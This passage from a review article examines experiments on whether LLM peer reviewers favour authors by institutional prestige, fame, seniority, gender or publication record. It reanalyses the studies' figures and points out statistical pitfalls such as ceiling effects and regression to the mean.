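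| QwQ 32B | 3.2% | 7.9% | 21.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 10.3% |

The paper highlights QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, which changed 21.4% of rejections to acceptances when shown a stronger-ranked institution. It also changed 17.5% when shown a weaker-ranked one, so prestige accounts for only the 4-point difference. That is about five papers if each group had 126, as the percentages suggest.

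Every comparison in the table favours the higher-ranked institutions. Their net gain ranged from 8 acceptances out of 252 papers with the smaller DeepSeek model to 17 with Gemini, or 3% to 7% of the papers. The effect is much smaller than the raw flip rates suggest, but an author whose paper was rejected because of affiliation would still have good reason to object.

Adding an author line affected the models differently. Compared with papers that had no author line, QwQ accepted more papers with one, even from a weaker-ranked institution. The DeepSeek models accepted fewer, even when the author worked at an institution like MIT. Gemini accepted more when the institution was stronger-ranked and fewer when it was weaker-ranked. The drop in rejections that Howell and colleagues found for named authors, even if real, may be specific to GPT-4o-mini.

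All of these counts depend on the cut-off, which the paper describes as the 31.7th percentile of the anonymous ratings. Taken literally, that cut-off would accept about two thirds of the papers, whereas ICLR accepted about a third. A stricter cut-off would have different papers near it and could change the flip rates considerably.

### Gender, seniority and publication record

To test gender, Macharla Vasu and colleagues used four male and four female English names, such as John Smith and Mary Smith, and affiliated every author with either MIT or the University of Gondar. The effects of gender were smaller and less consistent than those of affiliation. QwQ rated accepted papers from MIT higher under a woman's name in 18.0% of comparisons and higher under a man's in 12.2%. Mistral Small also favoured women, mainly at Gondar. Gemini favoured men by nearly 6 points on rejected papers from Gondar,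 but its gaps in the other three conditions were about 2 points or less.

GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured women in all four conditions, by 0.4 to 2.6 points, and by no less at Gondar than at MIT. In Howell and colleagues' audit, by contrast, the same model treated women relatively worse at less prestigious universities. The papers, names and prompts were different, so this result doesn't refute the audit's. But it is a reason not to assume that the audit's gender pattern holds for GPT-4o-mini in general, even though that pattern remained significant after correction.

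Seniority had a more consistent effect. The team kept the author's name and affiliation the same but described the author as either a senior principal investigator (the head of a research group) or an undergraduate. They tested each model on accepted and rejected papers with both stronger- and weaker-ranked affiliations, giving 36 sets of results. The senior author did better in 35 and tied in the other. The gap was largest for Gemini on rejected papers with a weaker-ranked affiliation, where the senior author scored higher on 47.6% of papers and the undergraduate on 1.6%.

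In another test, the prompt credited the author with either 100 publications at top venues or none. The author with 100 did better in all 36 sets of results. These are the figures for accepted papers with a stronger-ranked affiliation:

| Model | 100 publications higher | No publications higher | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.9% | 0% | 57.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 42.9% | 4.8% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 31.7% | 11.1% | 57.2% |
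| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.5% | 1.6% | 80.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 7.9% | 3.2% | 88.9% |

Publication record affected most of the models much more than affiliation did. For GPT-4o-mini, the net advantage from publication record was about 43 points, compared with 9 from affiliation. Affiliation had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 70B for accepted papers, but publication record gave a net advantage of 16 points. Gemini's net advantages were closer, at 21 points for publication record and 18 for affiliation.

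A likely reason is that the contrast is more extreme. An affiliation is weak evidence about an individual, whereas 100 top publications is an exceptional record and "none" explicitly indicates inexperience. Human reviewers also responded more to very eminent authors than to good universities. These tests had no version without the added detail, so they cannot show whether the models rewarded the strong record or penalised the empty one. They also seem to have used only 63 papers for each set of results, so one paper changes a percentage by 1.6 points.

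### Prestige or country

Because Macharla Vasu and colleagues matched their invented names to each institution's country, part of the apparent effect of prestige may be an effect of country or ethnicity. Four of the eight weaker-ranked institutions are in Vietnam, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, while none of the stronger-ranked ones are.

Language models differ in which countries they favour. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had models play a professor who could share an article, dataset or CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from poorer countries, while two small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, favoured people from the Global North.

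The best check within the audit is to compare universities in the same country. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used the same two names, Liam Smith and Olivia Johnson, for every American institution, so a comparison of two American universities changes neither the country nor the name. Their heatmaps count how many papers scored higher under one institution than under another:

| Model | Same-country comparison | Papers favouring each side |
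|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | MIT against Savannah State | 51 to 13 |
| QwQ 32B | MIT against Savannah State | 72 to 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MIT against Savannah State | 12 to 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | MIT against Savannah State | 52 to 22 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | MIT against Texas A&M–Kingsville | 37 to 19 |

The preference for MIT is clear in all five comparisons, so differences in country and name cannot explain the whole effect. GPT-4o-mini scored the MIT version higher than the TU Munich version on 30 papers and lower on 29, so switching from an American university and name to German ones did not consistently raise or lower the score. Switching from MIT to the less prestigious Savannah State changed the score on only slightly more papers, but consistently lowered it.

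The five comparisons don't fully isolate prestige. Savannah State is a historically Black university, so its name may also suggest the author's race. Each heatmap shows only four of the sixteen institutions, and Gemini's includes no lower-ranked American university. Gemini had the largest bias of the nine models, but its heatmap can't show how much of that bias would remain if the institutions compared were all in the same country.

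The win rates of individual institutions suggest that the models were not mainly responding to national wealth. The rates of the weaker-ranked institutions are comparable because each faced the same eight opponents. Savannah State, an American university, had the lowest win rate in five of the nine models, below every university in Africa and Vietnam. With Gemini, it won 6.2% of its comparisons, close to Gondar in Ethiopia (5.9%) and Midlands State in Zimbabwe (5.7%). Rostock in Germany won 11.5%, which might reflect a preference for its country or simply a better academic reputation.

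### The papers they tested

Howell and colleagues tested ten articles that had all passed review at a leading journal, and GPT-4o-mini seldom recommended rejecting them. The team expects affiliation to matter more for decisions on unpublished work, because more of those papers would be borderline. This is plausible, but affiliation may not change their scores by a larger amount. In the ICLR audit, the net advantage for stronger-ranked institutions was larger on rejected papers in six of the nine models, but never by more than 2.5 points.

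Some of the published papers may also have been in the models' training data. ICLR posts submissions online during review, and several of the nine models came out after the 2025 submissions had appeared. If the training data linked a paper to its real authors or showed that ICLR had accepted it, an invented author line might have less effect on the model. In that case, the audit would underestimate the bias on new work. Training on a paper would not by itself create a bias towards MIT, because the model is given the same paper under every affiliation.

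Both audits also gave each paper a single author. Most scientific papers have several authors, often from institutions of different rank, and neither audit can show whether a model would respond to the first author, the most senior author or the best-known university listed.

A later audit, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), avoided the problem of familiar papers by using 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, including rejected ones, that appeared after both tested models were trained. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave average scores of 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with invented, obscure-sounding ones, and Pixtral-Large gave 7.13 and 7.08. Alharbi concluded that affiliation had no effect, but these gaps of 0.06 and 0.05 points out of ten are about as large as those that Howell and colleagues reported as a bias.

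## Famous names, CVs and statements about where a paper comes from

Several teams have given language models cues to an author's standing that are stronger than a university's name, such as a famous person's name, a CV or a plain statement that the author is little known. The models usually scored a paper higher when its author seemed eminent. On scales that run to ten, the difference in score between eminent and obscure sources ranged from almost nothing to about one point. Some teams conclude that obscurity lowers scores more than fame raises them, but the evidence for this is weaker.

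### Three Turing Award winners

*Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which GPT-4o reviewed 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. In one version, the researchers replaced the authors' names with those of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In two others, they changed only the affiliations, using leading universities (MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford or Oxford) in one and leading companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta or OpenAI) in the other.

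GPT-4o wrote comments but gave no score, so Ye and colleagues trained another model on real reviews to predict a rating from a review's text. The share of papers with a predicted rating of at least 6, which at ICLR meant a borderline accept, was 36.8% before the change, 40.8% with the famous universities, 41.6% with the companies and 41.2% with the Turing Award winners.

Each increase is 20 to 24 papers out of 500. If each version had used a separate sample of papers, differences this large would occur by chance more than one time in ten. The evidence may be stronger than that because the same papers appeared in every version, but its strength depends on how many papers rose and how many fell. The laureates' net gain of 22 papers could come from 22 rises and no falls, or from 100 rises and 78 falls.

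Surprisingly, the names of three of the most famous people in the field helped no more than an affiliation with a good university. The scoring method may have hidden part of the difference, because it captured only differences that appeared in the wording of the comments. The experiment also had no obscure authors, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o would have marked them down.

### Prominent economists and random names

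A larger experiment tested names and institutions on the same papers. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, took 330 economics papers, three from each of 110 journals, and made 27 versions of each. One version was anonymous. Ten carried the name of a prominent economist, five men and five women from the top of the rankings on RePEc, an online index of economics research. Another ten carried a randomly generated name, and six carried only an institution. That makes 8,910 versions, and four models rated each one once. (The paper's introduction still gives the numbers for a smaller design with 30 papers.)

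The prompt called for a recommendation to one of the top five economics journals, on a scale from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). The table shows how much each author line changed the rating relative to the anonymous version. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Author line | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
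| Prominent men | +0.39 | (+0.03) | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Prominent women | +0.29 | (−0.04) | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Random men's names | +0.09 | (−0.05) | (+0.01) | (+0.03) |
| Random women's names | +0.10 | −0.08 | (+0.03) | (+0.04) |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Harvard | +0.24 | (+0.08) | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| London School of Economics | +0.15 | (−0.01) | (+0.06) | +0.07 |
| University of Cape Town | (+0.05) | (−0.06) | (−0.05) | (+0.03) |
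| Nanyang Technological University, Singapore | (+0.03) | (+0.03) | (−0.05) | +0.07 |
| Chulalongkorn University, Thailand | (+0.03) | −0.15 | −0.08 | (−0.02) |

All four models favoured MIT, and all except Claude also favoured prominent economists over anonymous authors. In those three models, a famous person's name usually raised the rating more than a famous university did, as it did with human reviewers. Gemma's rating rose more than three times as much for a prominent man as for MIT.

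Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that random names made no difference, but their figures show small effects in two models. GPT-4o mini rated papers about 0.1 points higher when they had any name on them, so fame accounts for only about 0.3 of the 0.39 points it added for prominent men. Claude rated papers with random names slightly lower than anonymous ones. As a result, it rated papers by prominent men about 0.08 points above those by random men, but almost the same as anonymous papers. An experiment that compares famous names only with no name can therefore overstate or understate the effect of fame.

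The score gaps between journals give a rough idea of how much these shifts matter. GPT-4o mini rated papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th about 0.30 points below papers from the top 25, and a prominent man's name raised its scores by more than that. With Gemma, the effect of such a name was about as large as the gap between journals ranked 26th to 50th and the top 25. The gap between the top 25 and unranked journals was much wider, at 1.2 points for GPT-4o mini and 1.4 for Gemma, and no name had an effect nearly that large. Journal rank is an imperfect measure of a paper's quality, but it is the only one here that doesn't depend on the models.

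The lower ratings for prominent women than for prominent men are harder to interpret. The difference was significant in GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama, but the random women's names did no worse than the random men's in any of the three. The five top-ranked women may be less famous than the five top-ranked men, in which case the models could be responding to fame rather than gender.

The models recommended rejecting fewer than 10% of the papers from ranked journals, so there were few rejections that an author's name could reverse. Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly with those of Huber and colleagues, who tested an unpublished manuscript. Pataranutaporn's team chose papers published after the models' training data ended so that the models wouldn't recognise them. That precaution is weaker in economics than in most fields, because economists often circulate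 working papers long before publication.

This design included no real but less prominent economists, but an earlier experiment did. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025), in a January paper with the same title, tested GPT-4o mini on 30 papers, three of them written by AI. They combined 30 names with nine universities or no affiliation, and a third of the names belonged to economists near the bottom of RePEc's top quarter. GPT-4o mini rated whether each paper should get past an editor on a scale from 0 to 10, and papers under prominent economists' names scored 0.38 points higher than those under lesser-known economists' names. The lesser-known economists did no better than random names, so GPT-4o mini was responding to fame rather than to whether the author was a real economist.

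### CVs and the ceiling on scores

A CV describes an author's standing even if the model has never seen the author's name. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, used CVs to separate information given in the prompt from information about famous people that a model learned in training. They tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on abstracts from arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science.

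The CV tests used 500 abstracts from five fields. A language model invented an impressive and an unimpressive CV for each first author. The models scored each abstract with the author's name alone, then with the name and one of the CVs. The fame test used another 1,000 abstracts, which the models scored first without an author and then under the name of one of 20 famous researchers in the abstract's field. The models gave every abstract ten scores from 1 to 5, for qualities such as the clarity of the research question, originality, and grammar and spelling.

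Many abstracts scored 5, the maximum, on several criteria before the models saw any CV or famous name, so an impressive CV could not raise those scores. This ceiling effect hides rewards but not penalties. The economics experiment probably had the same problem with Llama 3.3, which gave papers an average of 5.72 out of 6 in the team's main analysis. A famous name could raise that average by less than 0.3 points.

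Sajeva and Merialdo dealt with the ceiling by selecting abstracts by their average scores. They used only the lowest-scoring tenth to look for increases, and only the highest-scoring tenth to look for decreases with unimpressive CVs. They measured these changes from the same scores they had used to select the abstracts.

This creates a new problem, regression to the mean. An abstract can score in the lowest tenth because it is poor or because something incidental lowered its score that time. Incidental effects usually differ the next time, so the lowest group's scores tend to rise even if nothing relevant has changed, and the highest group's scores tend to fall for the same reason.

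Suppose a model rates 100 equally good abstracts at 4.0 on average. The exact wording of the prompt happens to lower ten scores to 3.5 and raise ten others to 4.5. An experimenter then adds a line unrelated to quality. Ten abstracts again score 3.5 and ten score 4.5, but which ones is random.

| Abstracts chosen on the original scores | Original average | Expected average with the irrelevant line | Apparent effect |
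|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ten | 3.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Middle eighty | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Highest ten | 4.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| All 100 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

An impressive CV as the added line would seem to raise the scores of the lowest ten by half a point, and an unimpressive one would seem to lower the scores of the highest ten by the same amount, even though the model in the example has no bias. Real abstracts differ in quality, so the false effect would be smaller in a real experiment.

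Sajeva and Merialdo had the models give their most probable answer each time, ran every test twice and got identical scores. The matching scores don't rule out regression to the mean, because a CV adds many words to the prompt and a model can react to extra text for reasons unrelated to the author's standing.

These tests lack a control, which would be a neutral CV or, in the test of fame, an ordinary name. If, for example, the lowest-scoring abstracts rose by 0.3 points with a famous name and by 0.2 with an ordinary one, fame could account for only 0.1 points of the rise. An ordinary name would also separate the effect of fame from the effect of naming any author, which appeared in GPT-4o mini's ratings of economics papers.

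The results are therefore difficult to interpret. Unimpressive CVs produced the most statistically significant changes, followed by famous names and then impressive CVs. Claude and Mixtral marked abstracts down most for an unimpressive CV but did not score them significantly higher for an impressive one. Llama 3 70B's scores rose most with impressive CVs, and the smaller Llama 3 8B was the least sensitive overall. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they contain more information about authors and institutions, though they say the cause is not yet clear. That explanation fits famous names better than invented CVs, because an invented CV supplies the information in the prompt, whatever the model's size.

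Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain all the changes in score. If it were strong among Claude's lowest-scoring abstracts, their scores should also have risen with an impressive CV, but they did not rise significantly. The consistent rise in Claude's scores with famous names is therefore harder to dismiss. The falls with unimpressive CVs are more doubtful, because the highest-scoring abstracts were already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise.

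The scores that Sajeva and Merialdo have released allow a better test. They paired each of 500 abstracts with an impressive CV and with an unimpressive one, so anyone can compare the two scores without selecting abstracts by a third score. The ceiling on scores would still hide some of the gap, but regression to the mean would not create a spurious one.

### Telling the model where a paper comes from

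The simplest cue is a sentence that states the source's standing. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the authors' details from 100 ICLR 2025 papers, 25 from each of the four decision categories, from rejection to oral presentation. They had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 rate each paper from 0 to 10, then repeated the review with an added sentence attributing the paper to either a "world-leading lab" or a "lesser-known institution".

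| Model | World-leading lab | Lesser-known institution | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.21 | −0.85 | 1.06 |
| GPT 5.1 | +0.29 | −0.59 | 0.88 |
| Average | +0.25 | −0.72 | 0.97 |

All four shifts are statistically significant, and 88% of the papers received lower ratings when attributed to lesser-known institutions. Even strong papers that ICLR had chosen for oral presentation lost points. On a ten-point scale, the gap of almost a full point is roughly ten times the shift that the affiliation audits found in GPT-4o-mini.

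Wang and colleagues write that the average penalty was more than four times the reward, but their averages give a ratio of 2.9. The ratio was about 4 for Gemini 2.5 and 2 for GPT 5.1, so the statement fits only Gemini.

The large effect may be partly due to where the sentence appeared. Wang and colleagues put it in the system prompt, the opening text in which a developer normally sets a model's role and rules. Developers train models to follow this text closely. If it says that a paper comes from a lesser-known institution, a reviewing model could reasonably take that as a hint to consider the institution, since there is no other obvious reason to mention it. Psychologists have a similar worry about volunteers who work out what an experimenter expects and behave accordingly.

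Stating where a paper comes from in the system prompt may suggest that the reviewer should use that information, whereas an author line on a title page doesn't, because nearly every paper has one. The experiment may therefore measure how far a model follows a hint about prestige, as well as how far prestige sways it unprompted. Researchers could separate the two effects by moving the same sentence from the system prompt to the manuscript, or by adding an irrelevant fact to the system prompt, such as the city where the authors work, and checking whether scores still change.

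The wording of the labels also matters. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues describe them as a "flagship laboratory" and a "small team". A small team can work at a famous university, so that version would mix prestige with group size. "Lesser-known" is also mildly critical, whereas the effect of a real affiliation depends on what the model already associates with the place.

In a later experiment, *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2026 on 600 ICLR 2026 submissions. A line beside each paper's title described the author as "a less established researcher with limited prior publications", a mid-career researcher with a moderate record, or a senior researcher with more than 100,000 citations. A fourth version had no author line. The models usually saw the title, abstract and introduction, and rated the paper 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

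Four of the models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5) gave the eminent author higher ratings than the less established one, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. GPT-5.6 Sol did not. The ratings move in steps of two, so Claude Opus 5's gap of 0.5 points would arise if about one paper in four moved up a step and the rest stayed the same.

Half a point is large given how little of the scale the models used. They gave 4.3 to 5.6 to papers that human reviewers had rated 2.7 on average, and 5.7 to 6.5 to papers rated 6.4. The models separated weak papers from strong ones by only about 1 to 1.5 points. Changing the author's description moved Claude Opus 5's scores by perhaps a third to a half of that gap.

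The average gap across all five models is less certain. Zhao and colleagues report 0.32 points in their comparison of amounts of text but 0.18 in their comparison of prompts, for what appears to be the same combination of text and prompt. The results for individual models fit the larger figure better, because even if GPT-5.6 Sol had no gap, the other four would bring the average to at least 0.30.

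Showing the models more of each paper reduced the bias but did not remove it. The average gap was 0.39 points when they saw only the abstract, 0.32 when they also saw the introduction, and still 0.32 when they saw the full main text. If prestige mattered mainly because the models had too little else to judge, the full text should have reduced the gap more than the introduction did.

These gaps are smaller than the 0.9 to 1.1 points that Wang and colleagues found on a scale of the same length. One would expect this if a sentence in the system prompt works partly as an instruction, but the two teams also used different models, papers and descriptions. Even the author line in the later experiment was artificial, since no real paper introduces its author by citation count.

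Stating someone's status can also help or hurt them depending on the task. In another part of the resource-sharing experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, the models chose among four people of different academic rank. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate over the postdoctoral researcher and the tenured professor in all but one of 1,568 decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose the PhD candidate for articles, but chose the tenured professor 73% of the time when the request was for the CV. None of the models judged a paper, so the results are almost no evidence about prestige bias in review, where senior authors nearly always did better than undergraduates. But they show that models can treat low status as a sign of need when the task is to share something scarce.

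### Whether penalties exceed rewards

Wang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers penalise lesser-known institutions much more than they reward leading ones, and that this could strengthen existing academic hierarchies. Sajeva and Merialdo also found penalties more consistent than rewards. Other experiments that included an anonymous version do not show the same pattern. The table's figures for Pataranutaporn and colleagues average MIT, Harvard and the London School of Economics as one group and the other three universities as another.

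| Study and model | Scale | Prestigious source | Less prestigious source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 | 0–10 | +0.21 | −0.85 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT 5.1 | 0–10 | +0.29 | −0.59 |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | 1–6 | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1–6 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | 1–6 | +0.10 | −0.06 |
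| Pataranutaporn and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | 1–6 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| Alharbi, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1–10 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Alharbi, Pixtral-Large | 1–10 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Howell and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini as editor | 1–100 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| Howell and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini as reviewer | 1–100 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

Only Wang and colleagues found a penalty clearly larger than the reward. The penalties in Alharbi's audit were also larger than the rewards, but both were so close to zero that the comparison means little. Howell and colleagues found no penalty, since even papers attributed to less prestigious universities scored slightly above the anonymous version. The human reviewers of the Nobel laureate's paper also responded more to fame than to obscurity.

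Part of the disagreement comes from the strength of the cues. Cape Town, Nanyang and Chulalongkorn are respected universities, so they were weak low-status cues in the economics experiment. "Lesser-known institution" is a much more negative description. A fair comparison needs high-status and low-status cues that are equally far above and below average, which none of these experiments established.

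It also matters what a model assumes about an author it can't see. Zhao and colleagues express this in a simple formula. A reviewer who doesn't know the author assumes some typical level of standing, and learning the author's identity then changes the score by

γ × (the author's standing − the assumed standing),

where γ is how strongly the reviewer responds to standing. An author above the assumed level gains and an author below it loses.

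Suppose standing runs from 0 for an unknown author to 1 for an eminent one, and γ is one point. If the model treats an anonymous ICLR paper as the work of someone at 0.75, an eminent name adds 0.25 points and an unknown name subtracts 0.75. The penalty is then three times the reward, even though the model responds equally to every step in standing. If the model placed the anonymous paper at 0.25 instead, the reward would be three times the penalty.

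The first case is very close to Wang and colleagues' reported averages of +0.25 and −0.72. Their result could therefore mean that the models score papers from obscure institutions especially harshly, or that they infer that a polished, anonymous machine-learning paper comes from a good laboratory. The formula is an assumption about how reviewers behave, and none of these teams measured what a model infers about an anonymous author. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the anonymous version scored, on average, between the versions attributed to the eminent and the less established author, so revealing an author's standing could raise or lower the score.

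A missing author line can affect the score in other ways too. In the January experiment on economics papers, GPT-4o mini scored anonymous papers 0.73 points out of ten below those of lesser-known economists. Papers by every kind of author scored higher than that anonymous baseline. The figure is imprecise because there were only 30 anonymous papers, but it shows how much the measured effect of an author's identity can depend on the baseline. A description of an average researcher, like the mid-career one that Zhao and colleagues used, would be a safer baseline than no description.

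The gap between eminent and obscure authors is a more reliable measure than the split between penalty and reward, because it doesn't depend on the anonymous score. The gap also matters more at a single-blind conference with a fixed number of places, since every paper there has an author line and shifting all the scores by the same amount would not change which papers get in. The split matters more where authors can choose to stay anonymous. An author from a little-known institution would gain about 0.7 points by staying anonymous if the reviewer behaved like the models that Wang and colleagues tested, but nothing if it behaved like GPT-4o-mini in the audit by Howell and colleagues.

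## Experiments that found little or no effect

Some experiments have found that an author's affiliation makes little or no difference to an LLM reviewer. Three of them tested medical abstracts, transplantation papers and machine-learning submissions. In all three, work with prestigious affiliations did slightly better, by about as much as other teams have reported as a bias. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to describe a small effect. The rest comes mainly from differences between models and in how strongly each experiment signalled an author's standing.

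### GPT-3.5 and the human comparison

Von Wedel and colleagues published an early test in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024. They combined 30 preprint abstracts with 30 affiliations and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, accept or reject them, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The acceptance rate was 1.7 percentage points higher for the higher-ranked affiliations. Shen and colleagues compare this with a 12.5-point difference in human review and take it as a sign that LLMs make affiliation bias negligible.

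The human figure probably comes from the American Heart Association's annual meeting, where the organisers began hiding authors' names and institutions on abstracts in 2002. *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* reports that the meeting accepted 51.3% of abstracts from prestigious American institutions before the change and 38.8% after it, a fall of 12.5 percentage points.

The 1.7 points are a gap between higher- and lower-ranked affiliations, whereas the 12.5 points are a change over time for prestigious institutions alone. The acceptance rate for less prestigious American institutions also fell, from 32.6% to 29.0%, so prestige can't account for the whole drop. The gap between the two groups narrowed by 8.9 points, from 18.7 to 9.8, and that reduction is the closest human equivalent to GPT-3.5's 1.7 points.

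The prestige effect among the Heart Association's reviewers was about five times as large as GPT-3.5's, but those reviewers judged different abstracts in different years and saw the authors' names as well as their institutions. Nielsen and colleagues changed only the affiliation on a fixed abstract, which is much closer to what von Wedel and colleagues did, and found almost no bias in human raters. GPT-3.5 therefore looks fairer than the Heart Association's reviewers but no fairer than Nielsen's raters.

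*Bias in Large Language Models (LLMs) for Kidney Transplant Publications*, a small, undated student project by Kligys, Kuppachi and colleagues, had three models accept or reject 40 published abstracts, with and without the authors' real affiliations. GPT-3.5 also looked much less even-handed here. Adding the affiliations raised its acceptance rate from 68% to 95% (13 to 18 of 19) for abstracts from prestigious institutions and lowered it from 81% to 76% (17 to 16 of 21) for the others. The project reports a statistically significant difference between the two groups once GPT-3.5 saw the affiliations, but an exact test comparing 18 of 19 with 16 of 21 gives a p-value of about 0.19.

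Without affiliations, the other two models accepted nearly every abstract (Mistral accepted all 40 and Llama 3 accepted 39), so adding a prestigious affiliation could barely raise their acceptance rates. Kligys and colleagues nevertheless concluded that these two models were the least biased.

### Transplantation papers and journal quartiles

Shen, who also worked on the student project, later tested affiliation on a larger scale. Her team collected 200 transplantation papers from 2024 and 2025, 50 from each quartile of a journal ranking. They hid the journals' names and had five open models, which anyone can download, guess each paper's quartile from passages that a search tool retrieved from the full text. Each model judged every paper once with no affiliation, once with a prestigious one and once with a less prestigious one.

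The table shows how many of the 200 papers each model placed in the top two quartiles. The p-values come from the team's test of whether the spread of papers across all four quartiles depended on the affiliation.

| Model | No affiliation | Prestigious | Less prestigious | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 185 | 187 | 185 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 155 | 167 | 163 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24 | 27 | 24 | 0.08 |
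| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 76 | 84 | 82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57 | 71 | 61 | 0.054 |

No p-value is below 0.05, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the models are free of affiliation bias, but their test was unlikely to detect a small bias. The gaps between the prestigious and less prestigious versions are 1 to 5 percentage points, with margins of error of about 5 points for Llama and up to 10 for DeepSeek. If a model places about half of all papers in the top two quartiles, reliably detecting a 2-point gap takes nearly 10,000 papers per version.

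The test also treats the three versions of a paper as unrelated papers. Counting how many papers moved up or down would be more sensitive, but the published totals don't show which ones moved.

All five gaps favour the prestigious affiliations, and they average 2.1 points, close to the 1.7 that von Wedel and colleagues found. If the models were independent and unbiased, all five gaps would favour the same side about one time in 16, so this result is only weak evidence of bias, but it is not evidence that the bias is zero.

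The two lowest p-values are weak evidence about prestige. Gemma's is low mainly because it put 19 papers in the bottom quartile when they had no affiliation, compared with 7 and 8 in the two versions with affiliations. Qwen's ten-paper gap between the prestigious and less prestigious versions is the largest in the table, but a gap that size would arise by chance about three times in ten. Shen and colleagues write that Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen tended to demote papers with elite affiliations to the third quartile, but in their counts all three models put slightly fewer papers there under prestigious affiliations than under less prestigious ones.

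The unusual task affects the result in two ways. The models were bad at it, and none got more than 35% of the quartiles exactly right, when random guessing would get 25%. Their best score for coming within one quartile was 84%, but always answering "second quartile" would score 75%. On the other hand, affiliation is a reasonable clue to where a paper appeared, because researchers at leading institutions publish more in leading journals. Using affiliations was therefore more justified here than in an ordinary review, which makes the small gaps more surprising.

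A weak contrast in prestige may partly explain this result. The team took its affiliations from a ranking of research institutions by citations, with America's National Institutes of Health at the top and the Walter Reed Army Institute at the bottom, but even Walter Reed is a well-known centre for medical research.

### ICLR submissions with planted errors

In Alharbi's audit of 165 ICLR 2026 submissions, two larger open models showed only small differences between prestigious and obscure affiliations. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored papers 0.06 points higher with prestigious affiliations, and Pixtral-Large scored them 0.05 points higher. With the authors hidden, the models' average scores were 7.43 and 7.11 respectively, within 0.05 points of their averages under either kind of affiliation. Alharbi gives no margin of error for the gaps, so they could be due to chance or to a real bias about as small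 as GPT-4o-mini's.

Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers to test whether the models would miss more errors when a paper listed prestigious affiliations. The errors included numbers in the abstract that contradicted the results and descriptions that didn't match their figures. The odds of detecting an error were 1.09 times as high with prestigious affiliations as with hidden authors, and 1.04 times as high with obscure affiliations. The p-values of 0.19 and 0.49 imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.96 to 1.24 and 0.93 to 1.16. Under the ordinary prompt the models found 12.1% of the errors, and even an odds ratio of 1.24 would raise that to less than 15%.

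This part of the null result is fairly precise, but the models caught so few errors that there was little room for prestige to lower detection. They missed nearly nine errors in ten under the ordinary prompt, and 78% when the prompt told them to cross-check the paper. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the models had not received. In Okike's study, human reviewers favoured famous authors but did not miss more errors in their papers, so error detection may be a poor test for prestige bias.

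The models' scores have a similar problem because they barely distinguish weak papers from strong ones. Human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to the clear rejects, 5.4 to the borderline papers and 6.8 to the clear accepts. When the models read only the text, their averages for all three groups fell between 7.0 and 7.2. With averages this close, the scores may have little room to show prestige bias or any other preference.

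Scores that fall in a narrow range can still contain information. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o score papers from finance conferences held in 2024. The scores averaged 81.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 2.4. Yet a paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in a top-three finance journal within two years, after adjusting for the authors' standing. A small shift matters more on such a compressed scale, where the 0.8-point gain that Howell and colleagues measured in GPT-4o-mini as an editor would be a third of a standard deviation.

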